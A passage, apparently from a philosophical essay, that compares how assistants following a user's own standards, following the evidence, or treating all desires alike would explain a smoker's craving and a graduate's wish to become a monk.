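The other form of equal treatment would be easier to spot, because the graduate would get a disputed theory about inheritance along with his list of monasteries.

The replies to the smoker become more alike if he adds that he hates needing nicotine. Because he has disowned the desire, an assistant that follows his standards would explain the craving in much the same way as one that follows the evidence. An assistant that treats desires alike could also explain the craving, if it would do the same for anyone who complained of a desire.

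The replies differ more when the graduate asks why he wants to be a monk. An assistant that insists on treating every desire equally would debunk his as much as it would debunk a smoker's desire to smoke. An assistant that follows the evidence would tell him that the inheritance theory is disputed and explains little about one man. An assistant that follows his standards would also ask about his own history, such as whether anyone had pressed him to join. He might then mention the chaplain who praised his rare spiritual gifts, and the assistant could ask whether he would still want to go if the chaplain had said nothing.
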